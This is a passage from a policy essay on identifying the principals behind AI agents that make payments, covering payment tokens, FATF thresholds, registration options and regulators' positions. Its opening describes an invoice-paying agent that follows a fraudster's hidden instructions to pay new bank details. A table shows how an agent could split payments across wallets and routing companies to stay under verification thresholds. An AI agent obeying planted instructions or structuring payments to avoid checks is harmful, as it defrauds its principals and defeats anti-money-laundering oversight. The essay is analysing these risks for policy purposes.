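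Every credential could be genuine in this case. The issuer had verified the business, the business had chosen the agent, and the amount was within its limit. A KYAPay token would also name the recipient that the agent asked to pay, but the issuer may be unable to confirm who that recipient is. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a token shows only that the principal had authorised the agent at the time of issue. They recommend a further check with the human for high-value actions, but a business that wanted to approve every £900 invoice would have little use for the agent.

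A narrower mandate might have stopped the payment. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose recipients. If the agent had held only the narrower permission, the bank could have rejected the fraudster's account because it was not among the verified details. But the owner would have to step in whenever a supplier really did change banks.

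British law doesn't clearly settle whether the owner authorised the payment. A payer can consent in advance, so the bank could argue that permission to pay invoices covered this one. The owner could reply that they never consented to the agent following a fraudster's hidden instructions. A separate scheme reimburses victims, including very small businesses, whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but its definition refers to deceiving "a consumer", so it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

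Investigators would face the same uncertainty if the new bank details belonged to a terrorist group. The record would correctly name the business as the payer, but the payment would look the same as a deliberate donation that the owner had disguised as an invoice. Investigators would need the original email and the agent's log to tell the two apart, which is why Gong includes evidence of instructions and tool use among the five checks. They would also need the fraudster's name, which they would be more likely to find at his bank than in the victim's credential.

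### What happens with one-cent payments?

The travel company's 1,000 weather look-ups cost one cent each, or $10 in total, far below FATF's $1,000 threshold for verifying occasional customers. Transfers below the threshold must still include the sender's and recipient's names, even if nobody has verified those names. If each look-up were a separate transfer between hosted wallets, the wallet companies might therefore have to exchange 1,000 pairs of names.

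A hosted wallet company must identify its customers no matter how little they spend, so the threshold matters mainly when a business serves customers without an account.

The routing agent that passes on other agents' payments could be such a business. Suppose a licensed company runs it and lets anyone use it without opening an account. A customer's agent sends 150,000 one-cent payments from one wallet to one recipient in a week, totaling $1,500. No single payment comes near the threshold, but FATF's standards require a business to add together payments that appear to be linked. These payments appear linked by their wallet, recipient and timing, so the company should treat them as one $1,500 transaction and verify the customer.

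The customer could make the link harder to see:

| How the customer sends $1,500 | What a routing company sees | Would it verify the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 payments from one wallet | $1,500 from one address | Yes, if it adds them up |
| 1,000 payments from each of 150 wallets | 150 addresses that send $10 each | Only if it notices that the wallets belong together |
| The same 150 wallets, divided among ten routing companies | 15 addresses and $150 in total | Probably not, because its own total is below $1,000 |

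The second and third arrangements would be tedious for a person, who would have to visit hawala shops repeatedly with small sums. An AI agent could easily create the wallets and send the payments.

The company also can't assume that similar payments are linked. If 150 unrelated travel companies each bought 1,000 forecasts from a popular data seller, the blockchain would show much the same pattern as it would for the customer with 150 wallets. A shared source of funds would be only a weak clue, because one platform may fund many clients' wallets. A rule strict enough to catch people who split payments deliberately would also require the company to question many innocent customers.

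KYAPay avoids the threshold because an issuer must verify every buyer before providing a payment token, whatever the amount. The $15 token could cover all 1,000 look-ups at one cent each if the assistant made them within five minutes. If the assistant spread them over a day, it would need up to 288 five-minute tokens, but the issuer could rely on the same identity check for all of them.

The pseudonyms would also help a seller add up one customer's payments. If the travel company uses 50 sub-agents through the software firm, it keeps the same pseudonym with that seller, who can tell that all 50 belong to one customer. If the travel company also used a second software firm, it would have a second pseudonym. Only the issuer could connect the two, and only if the travel company had used the same issuer for both.

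### From personal trust to signatures

The partner in Peshawar pays the wife because he trusts the Dubai operator, perhaps after years of doing business together. An outsider can't check that trust, and the two operators share few records that could be checked instead.

A data seller can check the assistant's token in a moment, without years of experience with the travel company or the software firm. The issuer also keeps a record that may still be available after the assistant has stopped running. But the seller has to trust the issuer. Agarwal and colleagues compare issuers to the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, but acknowledge that no agreed system yet exists for auditing issuers or removing bad ones. Each seller has to decide for itself which issuers to accept.

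A hawala network could grow for decades while outsiders had no way to check who had authorised a transfer. An AI agent's payments can include proof of who authorised them from the start, but only if its operator obtains a credential. The hidden operator of the routing agent would have no reason to apply for one as long as enough sellers accepted her agent's money without it.

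## Who should carry the duty, and at what cost?

The duty to identify an AI agent's principal is best placed on companies that run agents for clients and on the gatekeepers that handle payments. Authorities can find both, and both can ask for a name before money moves. Registering every agent would extend the duty to people who run their own agents, but it would cost more and depend on sellers refusing unregistered agents. Applying existing law costs the least and may be enough while agents still move little money.

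| | Register companies that run agents for others | Make gatekeepers identify principals | Register every agent that makes significant payments | Apply existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Companies with clients | Principals who pay through a bank, card or hosted wallet | Owners of agents above a threshold | Money transfer businesses, and payers who break sanctions or other laws |
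| Whom it misses | People who run their own agents, operators in hiding | Users of unhosted wallets | Owners who ignore the rule or stay below the threshold | Anyone the police cannot trace |
| Who pays at first | The companies | The gatekeepers | Every owner, and sellers if they must check | Victims and investigators |
| What data it collects | Client files and a list of agents | The principal's identity and the agent's permissions | A central list of agents and owners | Whatever gatekeepers already hold |
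| What follows a breach | Fines, or prosecution for operating unregistered | Fines or limits on the gatekeeper's licence | Removal from the register, fines for the owner | Existing penalties, usually after the harm |

### Registering companies that run agents

A company that runs AI agents for others, where those agents can make payments, would register once and keep a list of the agents, much as a money transfer business lists its payout agents. A software firm that runs such assistants for 300 clients would register, but a travel company that uses one of them would not, nor would a family with a shopping agent.

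The main argument for this policy is that the software firm may be the only business that knows whom a payment was for when it pools its clients' money in one wallet. The firm needs that record to bill its clients, so requiring the firm to keep it for five years would add little work.

US licensing rules give developers an incentive to avoid any power to pause suspicious payments. Registration could also remove that incentive if the duty fell on whoever runs the agent instead of whoever controls the money.

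The list of agents is harder to design. Payout agents are mostly shops, which don't open or close often. If each of the 300 assistants started 50 sub-agents a day, a list of AI agents would grow by 15,000 entries daily. A list of wallet addresses could be much shorter, with perhaps one address per client.

The authorities would also need to search every company's list at once, because if they had only a wallet address, they wouldn't know which company to ask. A central index could return the software firm's name and leave the clients' names in the firm's own files.

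This policy would not cover the travel company if it ran its own assistant, or anyone who downloaded a model to make her own payments. The hidden operator of the routing agent would have a duty to register, but no more reason to comply than she has now. The threat of prosecution for operating unregistered would be much stronger against a company with clients, offices and income.

### Making gatekeepers identify principals

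Gatekeepers already have customer files and can lose their licences. If a bank serves an agent without finding out whom it acts for, the authorities can punish the bank even if they never find the principal. Gorelov argues in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that US money laundering and sanctions rules might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. He also wants banks to confirm what each customer has allowed the agent to do, and to keep monitoring the agent afterwards.

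When an agent uses a customer's bank account, the bank knows the customer's name but may not know whether the customer authorised the agent. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He did not say how many accounts were involved, and some of the customers may have given permission that the bank could not see.

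Even when a bank can identify an agent, it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a family's agent buys a washing machine for $540, the bank sees the price and the shop, but not that the family set a limit of $600 or wanted only one machine.

With a hosted wallet, the gatekeeper is the wallet company, and it may have to find out whom its customer is acting for. If the software firm opened the account, the wallet company could identify the firm's 300 clients itself, repeating the firm's work. Or it could let the firm identify them and hand over a name when the police ask. The second arrangement is cheaper, but the wallet company would have to trust the firm's checks. That would be easier if the firm were itself registered and could lose its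 registration.

Gatekeepers may object that they would be doing other people's work. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 meeting that the law firm sponsored and Vanderbilt Law School co-hosted. Participants worried that if regulators could reach only financial institutions, the costs would fall on those institutions while the companies that supply the agents and payment protocols stayed unregulated. A bank that earns a few cents from an agent's payments but risks a large fine might refuse agents altogether, much as banks closed the accounts of hawala businesses.

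### Registering every agent that makes significant payments

Agent registration could cover the travel company that runs its own assistant, and even an agent with an unhosted wallet, if sellers refused to deal with unregistered agents. A data seller can refuse payment from the routing agent's operator even though it has no power to inspect her. Some roundtable participants proposed registries of verified agents for this purpose, and expected merchants, more than consumers, to decide which agents could trade.

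A threshold for "significant" spending would miss spending that is split among agents. Suppose the threshold is $1,000 a month. If the travel company's assistant spends $5,000, the company has to register it, but if 50 sub-agents with separate wallets each spend $100, none of them reaches the threshold. The law could add up everything that one principal spends, but the authorities would need to know which agents belong to the same principal, and they would lack that information for the agents they most wanted to identify.

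A lower threshold would cover the sub-agents, but also many harmless agents. A family would have to register an agent that buys its groceries, and the police would learn almost nothing from the entry because the family's bank already knows its name.

The penalty also has to fall on somebody other than the agent. Some roundtable participants thought that punishing an agent would have to work differently from punishing a person. If an agent is removed from a register, for example, its owner can start another copy and register it under a new name, unless the register also bars the owner. Requiring agents to act through an A-corp, a company with a recorded owner, would help, but only if sellers checked the credentials.

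Decentralised finance offers a warning about what happens without such checks, since hardly any country has managed to register a service there.

### Applying existing law

The first argument for adding no new rules is that the market is small. According to the roundtable notes, x402 payments had fallen well below their earlier volume by June 2026, which raised doubts about whether the early demand was real. OpenAI had withdrawn its pilot of instant checkout. If a government wrote detailed rules now, it might design them around products that nobody ends up using.

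It is also unsettled how far agent payments differ from what regulators already oversee. Several roundtable participants saw them as a continuation of earlier automation, because the law has coped with automated trading and with documents signed by AI systems. Others thought an agent's freedom to choose was new. An agent told to pay the fare whenever its user boards a train has almost nothing to decide, but one asked to find the best price on a camera may choose a seller its user has never heard of. Regulators would want to know whether somebody had paid for the agent to prefer that seller.

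For simple purchases, British law may already regulate the company that runs the agent. Choosing a washing machine for a customer is not a regulated activity, but starting the payment is, under the rules for payment initiation services. According to the roundtable notes, an agent's operator must therefore be authorised or work through an authorised business. On that reading, Britain already has much of a registration policy for companies that run agents, but no list of the agents.

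Business payments fit less well because a company may require two directors to sign a large transfer, and its bank would need to know whether an agent can stand in for one of them. The participants also found no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to software. Gorelov points out that US consumer protection rules may not make a bank liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes, so the customer could have to bear them.

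Existing law is better at holding people liable than at finding them. Some participants called the agent's identity a red herring, and one expected responsibility to depend on who owns the hardware. That may work for a robot in a shop, but the routing agent runs on a rented server, so knowing who owns the hardware would still not identify the agent's operator.

### What each policy adds for each way of paying

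The benefit of each policy depends on how the agent pays:

| Policy | Agent with access to a bank account or card | Agent with a hosted wallet | Agent with an unhosted wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register companies that run agents | Adds little if the principal owns the account, more if the company does | Police can learn which client is behind a pooled wallet | Works if the company registers and lists the address |
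| Make gatekeepers identify principals | The bank knows the account holder and would also check the agent's permission | The wallet company has to look past the software firm | Nobody carries the duty until the tokens reach an exchange or issuer |
| Register every agent | Adds an entry for a customer the bank already knows | Could connect the wallet to the principal | Could name the owner, if sellers refuse unregistered agents |
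| Apply existing law | The bank can name the account holder | The wallet company can name whoever opened the account | Police must trace the payments |

Finding the principal requires the least new regulation for bank accounts and cards. For hosted wallets, registering companies and giving gatekeepers a duty work better together. For unhosted wallets, agent registration has the most potential but is the least likely to work without help from sellers.

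### Where regulators stand

Regulators have mostly extended existing duties to cover AI agents, and Singapore has gone furthest towards a new check by gatekeepers. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) found two shared concerns in remarks by financial officials on opposite sides of the world on 16 November 2026. The officials wanted institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and a way to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

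In a speech that day, Barr recommended authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). These were his own views, and the Federal Reserve has not adopted them as regulation. He also warned that agents might notice signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits so fast that officials would have little time to respond. Better identification would not prevent such a run, which could happen even if every depositor were honest and known to the bank.

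Another Federal Reserve governor, Christopher Waller, had raised the issue of authentication in September. Banks have long had to confirm that a person making a payment is allowed to, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) describes AI as adding another layer to that task. Members of Congress considered AI agents along with stablecoins on 2 September, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). But FinCEN's proposal on stablecoin customers, the most detailed US text on identification in this area, does not mention agents.

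In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told developers on 24 November that some personal AI agents would need its authorisation at launch and that others would come to need it later. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA distinguishes between giving information and acting on it. Once its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, a company has to check whether it needs permission, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

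The FCA also expects banks to take full responsibility for AI that they buy from outside suppliers. It has asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet an agent controls, but has left the decision to them. The FCA plans a framework that will cover agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Treasury has signalled that its reform of payments law will also cover agents.

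Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), is building something close to the gatekeeper policy. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a common "know your agent" protocol on 19 November (Goh, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026). A bank would use it to identify the agent and learn whom it represents, what authority and instructions it has, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do and give it a separate secure channel.

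Chia advised consumers not to give agents their login details until such safeguards exist. A bank can't set stricter limits for an agent it can't tell apart from the customer. Agents with more discretion would face stronger checks under MAS's approach.

MAS will also set up a supervised trial, or sandbox, in which agents use digital money. In one part, a company's agent would monitor the company's cash and move money between accounts within limits the company sets. In the other, customers' agents would order payments in stablecoins or tokenised bank deposits, after the bank or payment company had verified each agent's identity and authority. Gan (2026), MAS's chairman, announced three national AI missions for finance in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, and one of them is safe transactions by agents.

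CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that separate MAS guidelines make financial institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions can phase them in and adjust them to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They would apply to a bank that deployed its own payment agent, whereas the protocol is for agents that customers bring.

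The European Union's general rules for crypto already cover much of the hosted-wallet case. According to the roundtable notes, regulated crypto companies there have the same customer identification duties as banks. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, has pointed out that financial institutions depend on a small group of technology vendors, which is relevant to the cost of any policy that relies on gatekeepers.

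According to Gordon, the International Monetary Fund raised a more basic difficulty in an April 2026 note, which is that the same prompt can lead an AI agent to different answers, while a payment system has to produce the same result every time. The travel company might give its assistant the same instructions on Monday and Tuesday, and the assistant might pay a different seller each day. Identifying the company would settle who was responsible for both payments, but making the payments predictable would require limits on sellers and amounts.

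Most of these officials want to know whether an agent has permission, which matters most for fraud and mistaken purchases. Police tracing criminal money instead want the principal's name, even when the agent did exactly as it was told. MAS's protocol would cover both needs, because it includes the question of whom the agent represents, but only for agents that deal with a bank or payment company.

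### Records of what people buy

Any of the new policies would create records about people's purchases, and AI agents could make those records unusually revealing. If someone worried about an illness subscribes to a medical journal today, her bank sees one payment a month. If her agent bought single articles for a few cents each, the payments would show what she had read. A competitor who saw the travel company's weather look-ups could similarly infer which towns the company planned to visit next summer.

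A central list of wallet addresses and owners would be especially sensitive because payments on a public blockchain are already visible without the owners' names. A thief who copied the list could link years of past purchases to the people who made them, and nobody could make the blockchain private afterwards. Keeping the records at many separate banks and wallet companies would limit the damage from any one theft, but police would have to find the right company before they could ask for a name.

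Supporters of identification reply that sellers don't need to see names, since some credential schemes show them only a pseudonym and leave the name with the company that checked it. That would protect the travel company from curious suppliers and competitors, but not from a hacker or dishonest employee who got into the checking company's file, so the amount of information in that file still matters. To identify a principal, the checking company needs the name, the proof of identity and the token's number, but not a list of the articles the agent bought.

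The loss of privacy from an agent register is still a prediction, and no large register exists yet. Roundtable participants described a clash between internet users' expectation of privacy and banks' need to identify customers, but they gave no example of harm from an agent register.

### Small developers and large networks

Checking a client's identity may be cheap compared with the other duties of a regulated business. Suppose a developer runs agents for 50 shops and charges each $20 a month, earning $1,000 a month. If an identity check costs $2, the developer pays $100 once. But if training, audits and a compliance officer cost $3,000 a month, the developer spends three times its income on them. A competitor with 5,000 shops would spend 3 percent of its income. These figures are invented, but at other prices, fixed costs would still take a larger share of a small company's income.

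One roundtable participant asked for regulatory relief for new companies and those with few payments. A full exemption would be risky, because a gang could divide its payments among ten small developers and none would have to identify it. Lighter duties could avoid most of that problem. A developer that handled less than $10,000 a month might have to register, identify clients and keep records, but not hire a compliance officer or pay for an audit. Ten such developers could still move almost $100,000 a month for the gang, but each would have a client's name on file for the police to investigate.

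FATF's standards already call for simpler checks where risks are low, but US regulators did not propose lighter identification duties for small stablecoin issuers.

The burden on AI developers is also only predicted. In early December 2026, the FCA's expectations were less than two weeks old, so it was too early to tell how many developers had given up. Low registration has been observed in hawala, but nobody has established whether the cost of compliance or weak enforcement better explains it.

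A small developer could avoid much of the expense by working through a company that already has a licence, but it would then depend on that company. If one payment network vouched for the software firm's agents and then dropped the firm after a dispute, payments for all 300 clients could stop on the same day. Roundtable participants feared that the market would settle on a few trusted providers and that switching would become increasingly expensive for customers.

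Some of this concentration has already begun, for commercial reasons. According to the notes, closed systems, in which one company controls every stage, are winning business while open protocols struggle to attract their first users. Identification rules could strengthen that lead, because a large network can spread the cost of checks over more customers.

A common standard would make it easier to change providers. MAS wants one protocol for all its banks, and participants at the roundtable discussed credentials that a user could sign for an agent without a network's approval. But a signature doesn't identify anyone unless a trusted company has checked who the signer is. Competing standards could also leave developers worse off than a single dominant one. Participants recalled that open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies, stalled partly because its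 standards were fragmented and banks were reluctant to open their systems.

### A push towards unhosted wallets

Strict duties on gatekeepers could drive some principals to unhosted wallets, where no business has to ask for their names. Criminals would have the strongest reason to move, but honest users might follow if banks refused their agents or took weeks to approve them. The authorities would then know more about the payments that still went through gatekeepers, but less about the rest.

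For AI agents, this too is a prediction. FATF has warned of a similar effect when banks drop hawala businesses and other risky customers, though nobody has measured its size. Chia noted that many financial institutions had yet to set terms or provide channels for customers' agents, so some developers may choose unhosted wallets simply because no bank will serve their agents.

Supporters of the gatekeeper policy can reply that staying anonymous also has disadvantages. Roundtable participants expected a certification system for agents to emerge, similar to the security standard for businesses that handle card data, and thought fewer merchants would accept agents without a certificate. An anonymous principal would also have trouble in a dispute. If the travel company paid $10,000 for hotel rooms that didn't exist, it would have to show a court that it owned the wallet.

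How many principals move to unhosted wallets would depend partly on how easy it is to stay with banks. An honest company would have little reason to leave over a five-minute check that works at every bank, but it might leave if it had to apply separately at each one. Singapore's sandbox could show how much such checks cost banks and how often they wrongly refuse an agent. It could not show how many principals had left, because the banks in the trial would not see payments made from unhosted wallets.
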